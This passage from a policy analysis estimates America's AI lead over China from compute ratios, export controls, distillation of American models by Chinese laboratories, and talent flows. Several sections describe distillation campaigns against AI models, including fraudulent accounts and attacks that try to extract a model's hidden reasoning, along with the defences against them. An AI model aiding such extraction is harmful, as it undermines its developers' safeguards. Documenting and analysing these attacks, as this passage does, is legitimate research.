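Rental is the largest of the four parts and the least certain. In one deal that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes, the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider. Each B200 provides about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so the deal provides roughly 37,500 H100-equivalents. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

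Chinese companies seem able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre, but the chips in a training run exchange data with each other inside the building, and only instructions and results have to cross the sea. The Financial Times, which Anthropic cites, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their leading models in Southeast Asia. An analyst should therefore count rented chips in full, though Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may restrict what companies can train on them.

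Late in 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on how data centres lend capacity to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have idle chips, and a Reuters report that Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has allegedly delayed its next models because it can get fewer advanced chips. Effective rules would produce both results, but a laboratory can delay a model for many reasons, and neither report shows how much of the million H100-equivalents China has lost.

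Congress has also debated the broader Remote Access Security Act, which, as the Carnegie Endowment explains, would widen the legal definition of an export to include remote access. If the Commerce Department then wrote rules under the new authority, cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and could face criminal penalties.

DeepSeek is responding to the shortage by moving to Huawei's chips and rewriting its software for them, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried earlier to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a single run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training. The food-delivery company Meituan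 claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Even if Huawei's chips remain poor for training, they can run models for customers and free Nvidia chips for research.

### From a count to a ratio

If American companies can use every chip that Chinese companies can't, they have about 17 million H100-equivalents to China's 2.8 million, a ratio of 6 to 1. If Washington stopped all chip rental to Chinese companies, China would have 1.8 million and the ratio would be about 10 to 1. Both ratios are somewhat too high because other countries own some of the chips counted here as American. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also estimates roughly 10 to 1, and Parrack estimates 9 to 1.

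Anthropic's paper says that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if controls were tighter. It attributes this to "one study" and doesn't describe the method, so the figure is harder to trace than the one for Huawei. The figure is plausible because it is close to the ratio from ChinaTalk's count without rental. The Institute for Progress estimates a much higher ratio, 21 to 49 times, but it counts only chips made in 2026 and assumes no exports or smuggling. The ratio is higher for new chips than for all chips because China's stock includes years of imports. Anyone who quotes a compute ratio should therefore state whether it covers one year's production or everything in use, and whether it includes rental.

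National totals may also be the wrong comparison, because individual laboratories train the models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, an average of at most 1.3 million each. If the best-supplied Chinese laboratory controlled a fifth of China's 2.8 million, which is only a guess, it would have 560,000. The three American laboratories would then average at most about 2.4 times as much.

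Comparing single data centres is another way to estimate the lead. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment, company statements and data on chips to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site with 7% of the record capacity is almost four doublings, or 27 months, behind, which would put Horinger about level with the largest site of August 2024.

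This comparison exaggerates China's disadvantage in training, because the largest cluster available to a Chinese company may be a rented one in Malaysia. The comparison is better evidence of what Huawei can build with its own chips. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when the largest American cluster will probably be several times larger than today's.

### From a ratio to months

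Converting a compute ratio into a time lag also requires the yearly growth in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A laboratory can double its effective compute by getting twice as many chips or by finding a method that needs half as many.

Let the leader's effective compute grow by a factor of g every year, and let the follower have 1/R as much compute today. Assume that both use the same algorithms. The follower then has the effective compute that the leader had t years ago, where

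g^t = R, so t = ln R / ln g.

In months, the lag is

lag = 12 × ln R / ln g.

If R is 10, the lag is about 15 months when g is 6 and about 9 months when g is 24. Faster growth by the leader shortens the lag because the leader passed the follower's present level more recently. The follower's growth affects the lag only through R.

The value of 6 is an estimate for algorithms alone. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared models that reached the same capability with different amounts of compute and found that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The value of 24 is this rate multiplied by a fourfold yearly increase in the compute of the largest training runs, close to the 4.2 that McGuire gives for the period since 2018. The estimate could also use the growth in chip sales instead, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts at 2.5 times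 a year since 2024, for a value of 15.

| Compute ratio R | Basis | Lag if g = 6 (months) | Lag if g = 15 | Lag if g = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | One laboratory against another (guess) | 5.9 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 6 | All chips, rental included | 12.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| 10 | All chips, no rental | 15.4 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| 25 | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 21.6 | 14.3 | 12.2 |

These growth rates are inputs for the analyst to vary. For example, Scott Alexander's rule that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years implies a g between about 3 and 10.

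The formula can also be used to check Anthropic's goal. An 11-fold compute advantage gives a lag of 16 months if g is 6 and 9 months if g is 24, so a lead of about a year is a reasonable expectation. A lead of 24 months, the upper end of Anthropic's range, would require 36 times China's compute if g is 6 and 576 times if g is 24. Reaching it would therefore take some advantage besides chips.

That advantage could come from algorithms that the leader keeps secret. If the leader's algorithms are A times as efficient as the follower's, the lag becomes 12 × ln(R × A) / ln g. Algorithms twice as efficient would add 2.6 months to the lag when g is 24 and 4.6 months when g is 6. Even algorithms that everybody knows may help the two sides unequally. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a greater advantage over the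 older design it replaced as models get larger. A laboratory with fewer chips benefits less from such an improvement.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports on an analysis by METR, which spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, and ruled out larger training runs as the reason. Its best guess was that AI was helping with the research.

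If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the speed of progress doubles ln g and halves every lag in the table. But the formula assumes that Chinese laboratories share the new methods. If the acceleration comes from models only Anthropic has, they can't share it, so A grows and the American lead gets longer.

### Small training runs at the frontier

In December 2026, Anthropic released information that complicates the compute explanation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

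China could easily carry out a run of 10^26 operations. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that peak speed, a typical assumption, the run needs about 32,500 H100s for three months, or around 1% of China's total. Tencent's rental in Japan would be enough, and less than half of Horinger would be enough on paper.

So the size of the final training run can't be what keeps Chinese laboratories behind Anthropic. Their lack of compute could still hold them back before that run, by limiting their experiments. They also need chips to serve customers, whose payments fund the research. McCandlish still considers compute essential to AI development.

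Kaplan's data on older models show how much performance can change without a bigger base model. He compared pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. o3's higher score came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but a rival that learns to do it well can gain a great deal without a larger cluster.

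The disclosure covers only one company, and McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other American laboratories may depend more on large runs. The disclosure also affects the choice of g. If Anthropic's runs grew more slowly than fourfold a year while its models improved faster than before, the algorithmic part of g must be well above six, and g as a whole could still be 24 or more.

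### Whether the controls preserve the lead

McGuire and Epoch AI both believe the controls work. China can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so SMIC's circuits are only about half as dense as those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. The controls on memory limit how many chips Huawei can finish. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports the same impression from a visit to several Chinese laboratories, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry.

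Ding worries, however, that the controls push China to build its own chips. Hugging Face suggests that the rollout of Chinese chips did speed up as the rules tightened. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions, though Huawei benefits if customers and American officials believe that. Epoch itself says the controls could help Huawei, because Chinese laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips use Huawei's instead and help find and fix the faults in its software. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way.

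Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for such a response in software. Around major American policy announcements, developers made more copies of open-source language-model projects to modify them. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute. Other events in those years could have contributed to these changes, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association. Their results suggest that the controls encouraged efficiency and openness, which may matter a lot for worldwide adoption. The results are not evidence that China has more compute than it would have had without the controls.

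That last comparison is the one that matters for the lead. Controls can speed up Chinese chipmaking and still leave China with less compute, as long as the extra chips it makes are fewer than the foreign chips it loses. With only Chinese memory, Epoch expects Huawei to produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028. Even on the extreme assumption that Huawei would have produced none of them without controls, China would have less compute that year if it could otherwise have bought more than a million H200s. McGuire considers sales of three million in 2026 alone. The Institute for Progress estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would cut America's advantage in 2026 chips from at least 21 times to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

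The controls very probably preserve an American advantage in compute over the next two or three years, but the case is weaker after 2030. Huawei plans to start stacking the processing layers of its AI chips in 2030, which would offset part of its disadvantage in printing circuits. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory makers, Epoch calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but more than 12 times Huawei's output in 2026.

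### When the lag is shorter than compute predicts

With a ratio of 6 to 10, compute alone predicts a lag of roughly 7 to 15 months. The corrected lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro was two to six months, and probably around four. The formula can be turned around to express the difference as a ratio:

implied R = g^(lag/12).

A four-month lag implies a compute ratio of 1.8 if g is 6 and 2.9 if g is 24. Chinese laboratories therefore perform as if the United States had two to three times their compute, but it has perhaps six to ten times as much. Something is making up for the remaining factor of two to six.

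Part of the explanation may be that compute should be compared between laboratories rather than countries. The guess of a 2.4-fold difference between individual laboratories implies a lag of 3.3 to 5.9 months, which fits the measured lag without any other cause. American companies may also use a larger share of their chips to serve customers, or Chinese researchers may waste less compute because it is scarcer for them. Chinese laboratories can also copy American models, most directly by distillation.

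If copying explains most of the gap between the observed lead and the 7 to 15 months estimated from compute, American companies could lengthen the lead by preventing copying, perhaps to that full estimate. If the gap exists because Chinese laboratories use their chips well, better defences against distillation will do little to lengthen the lead. A planner who counts on the longer lead in advance is therefore assuming that copying is the main explanation.

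The new limits on rental offer a partial test. If China lost all its rented capacity, its compute would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The formula predicts that its lag would then grow by 3.0 months if g is 6 and by 1.7 months if g is 24. The effect will appear only in models that Chinese laboratories train after the limits took hold. If the lag grew by much more than three months, that would mean the laboratories had also lost something besides chips.

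## Testing how much the follower copies from the leader

Besides access to chips, Chinese laboratories are most likely to lose access to American models. How much that would slow them depends on where their progress comes from. A laboratory that learns mainly from a rival can stay close behind without spending much, but it runs out of things to copy as it catches up and has less to copy when the rival slows down. One that makes its own discoveries can overtake its rival, and it keeps its speed whatever the rival does. Either kind could trail by four months for years, so an analyst can't tell from the lag alone which kind China has.

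How much Chinese laboratories copy from American ones affects c, the pacing formula's term for Chinese speed as a share of normal American speed. If they mostly copy, c falls when American companies slow down, so the same lead allows a longer delay.

### Four channels

The simplest way for the follower to copy is to use what the leader publishes. The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* recounts that in November 2023 the Chinese startup 01.AI topped a ranking of open models with a system that used technology from LLaMA, which Meta had released openly. At the time, industry insiders put China at least a year behind the United States. By July 2025, Chinese companies had their own open models that ranked among the world's best, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*.

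Western models now also learn from Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites Inkling, a Western model that learned partly from Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot's openness makes this legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors.

Distillation takes more work. A developer collects tasks, has a stronger model solve them, and records the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then trains its own model to predict that text, which gives the model a rough version of the skill. For example, Reuters found that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve one of Alibaba's models.

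In reinforcement learning, which comes after this stage, the student has to learn from its own attempts, so a rival's answers are of little use. But a rival's model can still grade those attempts or help write new tasks.

Theft of a model's parameters would do more damage than either. The thief would have the entire model at once, and the lag would drop to almost nothing until the next American release. People sometimes confuse this with distillation, which yields only the model's answers. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes a White House memo on foreign groups breaking into American networks, but the campaigns are distillation, and according to the memo the copies lack the originals' full capabilities. A theft of parameters might stay secret for a long time. An analyst should therefore treat it as a separate risk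 of suddenly losing the lead and leave it out of c. Stolen training methods would have a longer effect, because the thief could apply them to the next model too. Researchers who change employers can take some of this knowledge with them.

Finally, a follower learns something just by seeing that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview showed that models became much better at hard problems when they reasoned at length. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. SemiAnalysis found that open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model of the reasoning era, and about five to six months to match the first ones of the agent era that followed. The shorter lag could mean that followers are getting better at copying or better at research. Washington can't prevent this kind of learning while American companies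 sell their models, although a slowdown would give China fewer successes to learn from.

### The accusations and who makes them

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax valued outputs from the newest American models.

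Anthropic has a stake in the conclusion as well as in its own product. It wants chip controls, and it argues that people wrongly take China's rapid progress as proof that such controls don't work, when much of that progress depends on American models. Its case for the controls is stronger if distillation explains more of China's progress.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) names six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's three. The three US agencies say that these firms have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) since at least late 2024, often through resellers who hide where a request comes from. They conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the firms'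 development. That conclusion doesn't follow, since a company may copy a great deal because copying is cheap and still owe most of its progress to other work.

The advisory also has a problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, so the charge may still be right, but the agencies were careless with a detail that outsiders can check.

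China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), said that American companies distil Chinese models extensively. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the Foreign Ministry credited Chinese progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond. The Commerce Ministry defended distillation as normal practice, which is hardly a denial that it takes place, so the open question is how much it contributes to Chinese progress.

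Reuters investigated this in November 2026 by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In its report, carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side had an interest in the answer it gave. The documents show that distillation is common in Chinese industry, but many of them concern small models trained on the outputs of old American ones, so they are weak evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek reached the frontier.

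### The case that copying matters less

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, examined Anthropic's numbers in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to make a noticeable difference to its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is substantial compared with the 20 billion in the comparable dataset for Olmo 3. But some teachers' answers make a student worse, and finding the useful ones is a research problem. Lambert doubts that anyone could measure the benefit as a number of months.

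By August Lambert thought that distillation was becoming less important, because reinforcement learning accounted for a growing share of a model's final performance. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says that distillation helps most when a laboratory enters a new field and needs a first set of worked examples. He also disagrees with the agencies' claim in the advisory that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in July, so he thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect. The agencies may have evidence that he lacks, and Moonshot could have added some Fable data in the last weeks of training, but most of the work on Kimi K3 must have come earlier.

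In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the strongest claim for the follower's independence. Beren argues that American companies buy the same kind of worked examples from human experts, that China has plenty of experts it could pay, and that Chinese laboratories distil because it is cheaper. They could also do without the examples. DeepSeek trained one reasoning model through reinforcement learning alone, though it was less efficient and somewhat erratic. Both Beren and Lambert have a stake in the debate, since Zyphra itself distils from other models and Lambert worries that a crackdown would hurt American developers of open models, but their technical points are easier to check than the agencies' claims.

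Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, drew a simpler conclusion from the advisory, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Lambert offers a counterexample from Anthropic's products. A mid-sized Claude Sonnet model was once better than the larger Opus model, partly, he believes, because Sonnet had learned from Opus. Copying makes it harder to overtake the leader, but a model that learns from another can still surpass it with further training.

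Comparing the two stages of training gives a rough estimate of how much copying helps. Distillation contributes mainly to the later stage, after a model has learned to predict ordinary text. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi relays an estimate that the model was about eight months behind in the first stage, and guesses that it was six months behind overall. Better later training therefore made up about two months. Some of that gain came from Moonshot's own ideas, so copying in the later stage was worth two months at most. Developers also mix distilled text into the first stage, which could raise the total. If two months is about right, ending distillation would lengthen the lead usefully but leave it well short of a year.

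### Methods that American laboratories adopt

A more direct test of independence is whether American laboratories adopt Chinese methods. An analyst could list the new techniques in Chinese technical reports and count how many appear in American models within a year, then do the same for American techniques in Chinese models. If Chinese laboratories only copied, their reports would contain almost no new techniques.

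Chinese laboratories may have developed important methods of their own. Moonshot built Kimi K3 with two of its own designs for moving information through the model, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. It says that these and other changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. American companies may also have copied Chinese ones. Beren notes that Microsoft made a point of training reasoning from scratch in a recent model, as DeepSeek had done publicly more than a year earlier. This is a weak case of adoption, because OpenAI had already shown that such reasoning was possible. Inkling's use of Kimi is a weaker case still, because it involves a model's outputs rather than a new method.

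The test is biased towards finding dependence. The leading American companies publish few details of how they train models, so they could adopt a Chinese technique without anyone outside noticing. A long list of known adoptions would be good evidence that China innovates, but a short list would be only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Tasks with no American answers to copy

American companies train their public models to refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks. A laboratory that depends on those models' answers should therefore produce models that are unusually weak at hacking. Kimi K3 was unusually weak in the joint British and American tests that The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 software-flaw tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in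 none. In AISI's simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

Other explanations are possible. Weaker models struggle with long tasks in every field, and a developer may leave hacking out of the training on purpose. Kimi K3.1 Pro also improved greatly on Moonshot's own hacking test. If independent testers confirm that improvement, Moonshot must have found a way to teach hacking without many American examples.

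GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgment in computational biology, provides another check. Fable 5 refused most of its questions, yet thezvi reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher on it than Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. This is only a hint that Moonshot can do well without the best teacher, because Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 may have answered similar questions for a distiller.

A cleaner test would use skills that first appear in a model only a small group can use. From April to June 2026, Chinese laboratories could read about what Claude Mythos Preview did but couldn't easily collect its answers. If they had matched it on some task during those months, they could hardly have done so by copying its outputs. Kimi K3, released in July, was still clearly behind it. That result is weak evidence because three months is a short time to catch up, but a longer delay before the next public release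 would make the test more informative.

### The lag before and after autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 American companies made distillation harder, which comes close to an experiment on how much followers rely on it. Anthropic described stronger defences in October. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks designed to extract a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November. Lambert thinks that answers are very hard to train on without the reasoning, so blocking access to it could remove much of the value of distillation. But the attackers worked for OpenAI, and outside attackers may find other methods. They can also keep using the answers they have already collected.

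Mozilla's figure of a 4.4-month lag dates from before the change, and Raschka's figure of three months dates from after it. The two figures use different scales, so they don't show that China got closer, but they also give no sign yet that it fell behind. The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware raised in November is a projection.

The defences are also too new to have had much effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, so Moonshot had trained it before OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. The first useful evidence will come from models whose later training began after mid-November, and few of those will appear before 2027.

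Even then, a longer lag might have another cause, because the US government restricted the rental of foreign chips at about the same time. Losing all rented capacity would alone add an estimated 1.7 to 3.0 months to the lag. Separating the effect of chips from the effect of copying requires comparing laboratories, with every model scored on the same version of an index.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent startups distil because they lack good data, while companies such as Alibaba can draw on their other businesses. The agencies have since accused Alibaba of distilling too, but it may still need American outputs less. The rental limits should hit Alibaba and ByteDance hardest, since both reportedly train their main models abroad. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that it is struggling without American models' reasoning.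 If DeepSeek falls further behind in 2027 while ByteDance keeps up, copying probably mattered more than chips, and the opposite result would suggest that chips mattered more. Z.ai's results can't separate the two effects, because it has allegedly delayed models for lack of chips and is also accused of heavy distillation.

Comparing progress across skills offers a second clue. Lambert's account implies that losing distillation would first slow a laboratory's progress in fields that are new to it, where it needs examples to get started. A shortage of chips should slow progress in old and new fields alike.

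### China's speed when America slows

Suppose American companies slow down without closing any of these channels. Chinese laboratories can keep copying at first, because the American models ahead of them still exist. As they catch up, less remains to copy, and they have to rely more on their own research. A simple way to express this is

c = i + (1 − i) × G/G0,

where G0 is the lead when the slowdown starts, G is what remains of it, and i is the speed that Chinese laboratories could manage with nothing left to copy. At the start c is 1, because China has been roughly keeping pace. It falls towards i as the lead disappears.

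If American companies run at a fraction s of normal speed and i is greater than s, the lead is gone after

T = G0/(1 − i) × ln[(1 − s)/(i − s)] months.

If i is no greater than s, China never quite catches up.

For a high case, i could be 0.9. One reason to choose a value this high is Beren's argument that losing access would be inconvenient, but that Chinese laboratories have the engineers and data to carry on. A high value also fits the idea that copying saves a fixed couple of months on each new skill, because losing that saving would lengthen the lag once and then leave China's speed much as it was.

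For a low case, i could be 0.6. thezvi believes that China has deliberately chosen to follow quickly, and that learning to lead would be slow and expensive even if America paused. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* likewise argues that China keeps up only with American help, so a slowdown would not necessarily give China the lead. Both values of i are judgments that the tests above could improve.

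| Case | i | US speed (s) | Months until a 7-month lead is gone | Delay bought (months) | Average c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.5 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 0.95 |
| Low | 0.6 | 0.5 | 28.2 | 14.1 | 0.75 |
| High | 0.9 | 0 (full stop) | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.95 |
| Low | 0.6 | 0 (full stop) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0.78 |

If American companies slow to half speed, a one-year delay requires a starting lead of about 11 months in the high case and six months in the low case. A four-month lead would allow a delay of four and a half to eight months. Chinese companies' dependence on American models helps far less if American companies stop completely, because their Chinese rivals can close most of the gap by copying models already on sale.

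Blocking every channel would bring c down to i immediately. At half speed, a seven-month lead would then last 17.5 months in the high case instead of 15.6, and almost six years in the low case. Nobody can block all four channels, and Lambert thinks it is nearly impossible to stop even distillation while companies sell access to their best models. Neither case includes the possibility that the Chinese government sees the slowdown as an opportunity and spends heavily to exploit it, which could push c above 1.

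The evidence so far fits the high case somewhat better, because Chinese laboratories have shown they can do the reinforcement learning that now matters most. The best argument for the low case is that American companies were first with reasoning models and reliable agents. If a Chinese laboratory introduced the next ability of that importance, it would be strong evidence against the low case.

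## Reading talent flows

Whether a Chinese laboratory can introduce the next major ability depends partly on who works there. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026, found that more top AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. Another Carnegie study, published ten months earlier, found that almost nine in ten of the Chinese researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 were still there. Both findings can be right, because the first compares where top researchers work now and the second tracks whether one group stayed in the United States.

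### Stocks, flows and the pipeline

A stock is the number of researchers who work in a country at a given date. A flow is the number who move in or out during a period, such as a year. The pipeline is the people still in training, who will join the stock later.

Most figures on the stock of AI talent come from conference papers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, draws on researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. It uses them to represent roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. It records where each researcher took a first degree, went to graduate school and worked, and treats the country of the first degree as the country of origin.

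Carnegie has continued the series. The table's 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the later ones from Carnegie's counts in Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* (2026). "Chinese-trained" means having a first degree from China.

| NeurIPS year | All authors: work in US | All authors: work in China | All authors: Chinese-trained | Chinese-trained: work in US | Chinese-trained: work in China |
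|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | 29% | 56% | 37% |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% | 46% | 32% | 57% |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% | 57% | 21% | 69% |

The number of researchers working in the United States probably grew even as the American share fell sharply, because the number in China grew much faster. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number working in the United States more than doubled, and the number of Chinese-trained authors among them roughly tripled.

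According to a related figure that Qian cites, 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025 were of Chinese origin. Carnegie's counts match this figure. Of the 3,514 people in its sample who work in the United States, about 1,250 trained in China (21.2% of the sample's 5,903 Chinese-trained authors). Carnegie reports that the Chinese share of researchers in the United States has risen by four percentage points since 2022. But according to KrASIA, MacroPolo originally put the 2022 share at 38%, which would mean that the share has fallen by two points. The sample also changed, from a small random one to the 10,280 authors (of 25,677) whose education Carnegie could trace. The safe conclusion is that the share is more than a third.

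### Researchers who stop publishing

Paper counts miss researchers whose employers keep their work secret. Google employed more of the NeurIPS authors than any other institution in 2022, but by 2025 it had fallen to seventh in Carnegie's ranking, and Microsoft and Meta had dropped out of the top ten. Stanford HAI found that companies' contributions to the 100 most-cited AI papers also fell, from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Yet companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025. A professor who joins Anthropic and stops publishing is no longer counted in the American stock, despite working closer to the frontier than before. China's DeepSeek still publishes long papers with hundreds of authors, so paper counts probably make the United States look weaker than it is.

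Another method is to count the affiliations printed on papers. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) did this for every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua University came first in their count and Google second. This method includes people who have no public CV, but an affiliation doesn't show where a person came from. Affiliations can also be missing. In Stanford HAI's wider data, 39% of AI publications in 2024 had no known country.

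Measuring flows requires employment histories, which show when a person moved. Some published "flows" don't use them. Carnegie reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025, and that 30 Chinese-trained researchers work in the United States for every American-trained one in China, down from 46 in 2022. Both figures compare the country of the first degree with the country of work, so they add up decades of movement and still count a person who left Beijing in 2005.

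Analysts measure the talent pipeline by counting students and degrees. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) found strong growth over a decade in the American degrees it classified as relevant to AI software or hardware, mostly at the bachelor's and master's levels. Non-citizens made up a significant share of the graduates. Degree counts leave out physicists and mathematicians who learn AI later, and they don't show where graduates go to work.

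### The hundred who were already there

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 were Chinese-trained and worked or studied at American institutions at the time. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere, a loss of about 2.3% a year. With only 100 people, the true retention rate could plausibly be from 79% to 92%, but even 79% would be far from a mass departure. The observed 87% is also close to the historical norm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 91% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later.

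The follow-up doesn't cover people who arrived or graduated after 2019. Pan Zizheng, for example, finished a doctorate in 2023 and chose DeepSeek over Nvidia. The Business Times' *归国者* describes his case and cites an analysis by The Economist of NeurIPS authors from China who had taken graduate degrees abroad. The share who had gone back rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This group includes new graduates and people who studied outside the United States, so the increase doesn't contradict the 87%.

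### DeepSeek's authors

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, started instead with people who had worked on Chinese models. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart (2025) traced the careers of the researchers behind DeepSeek's first five papers. Only 24% had ever had ties to an American institution, and most of those had stayed for a year. An update by the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

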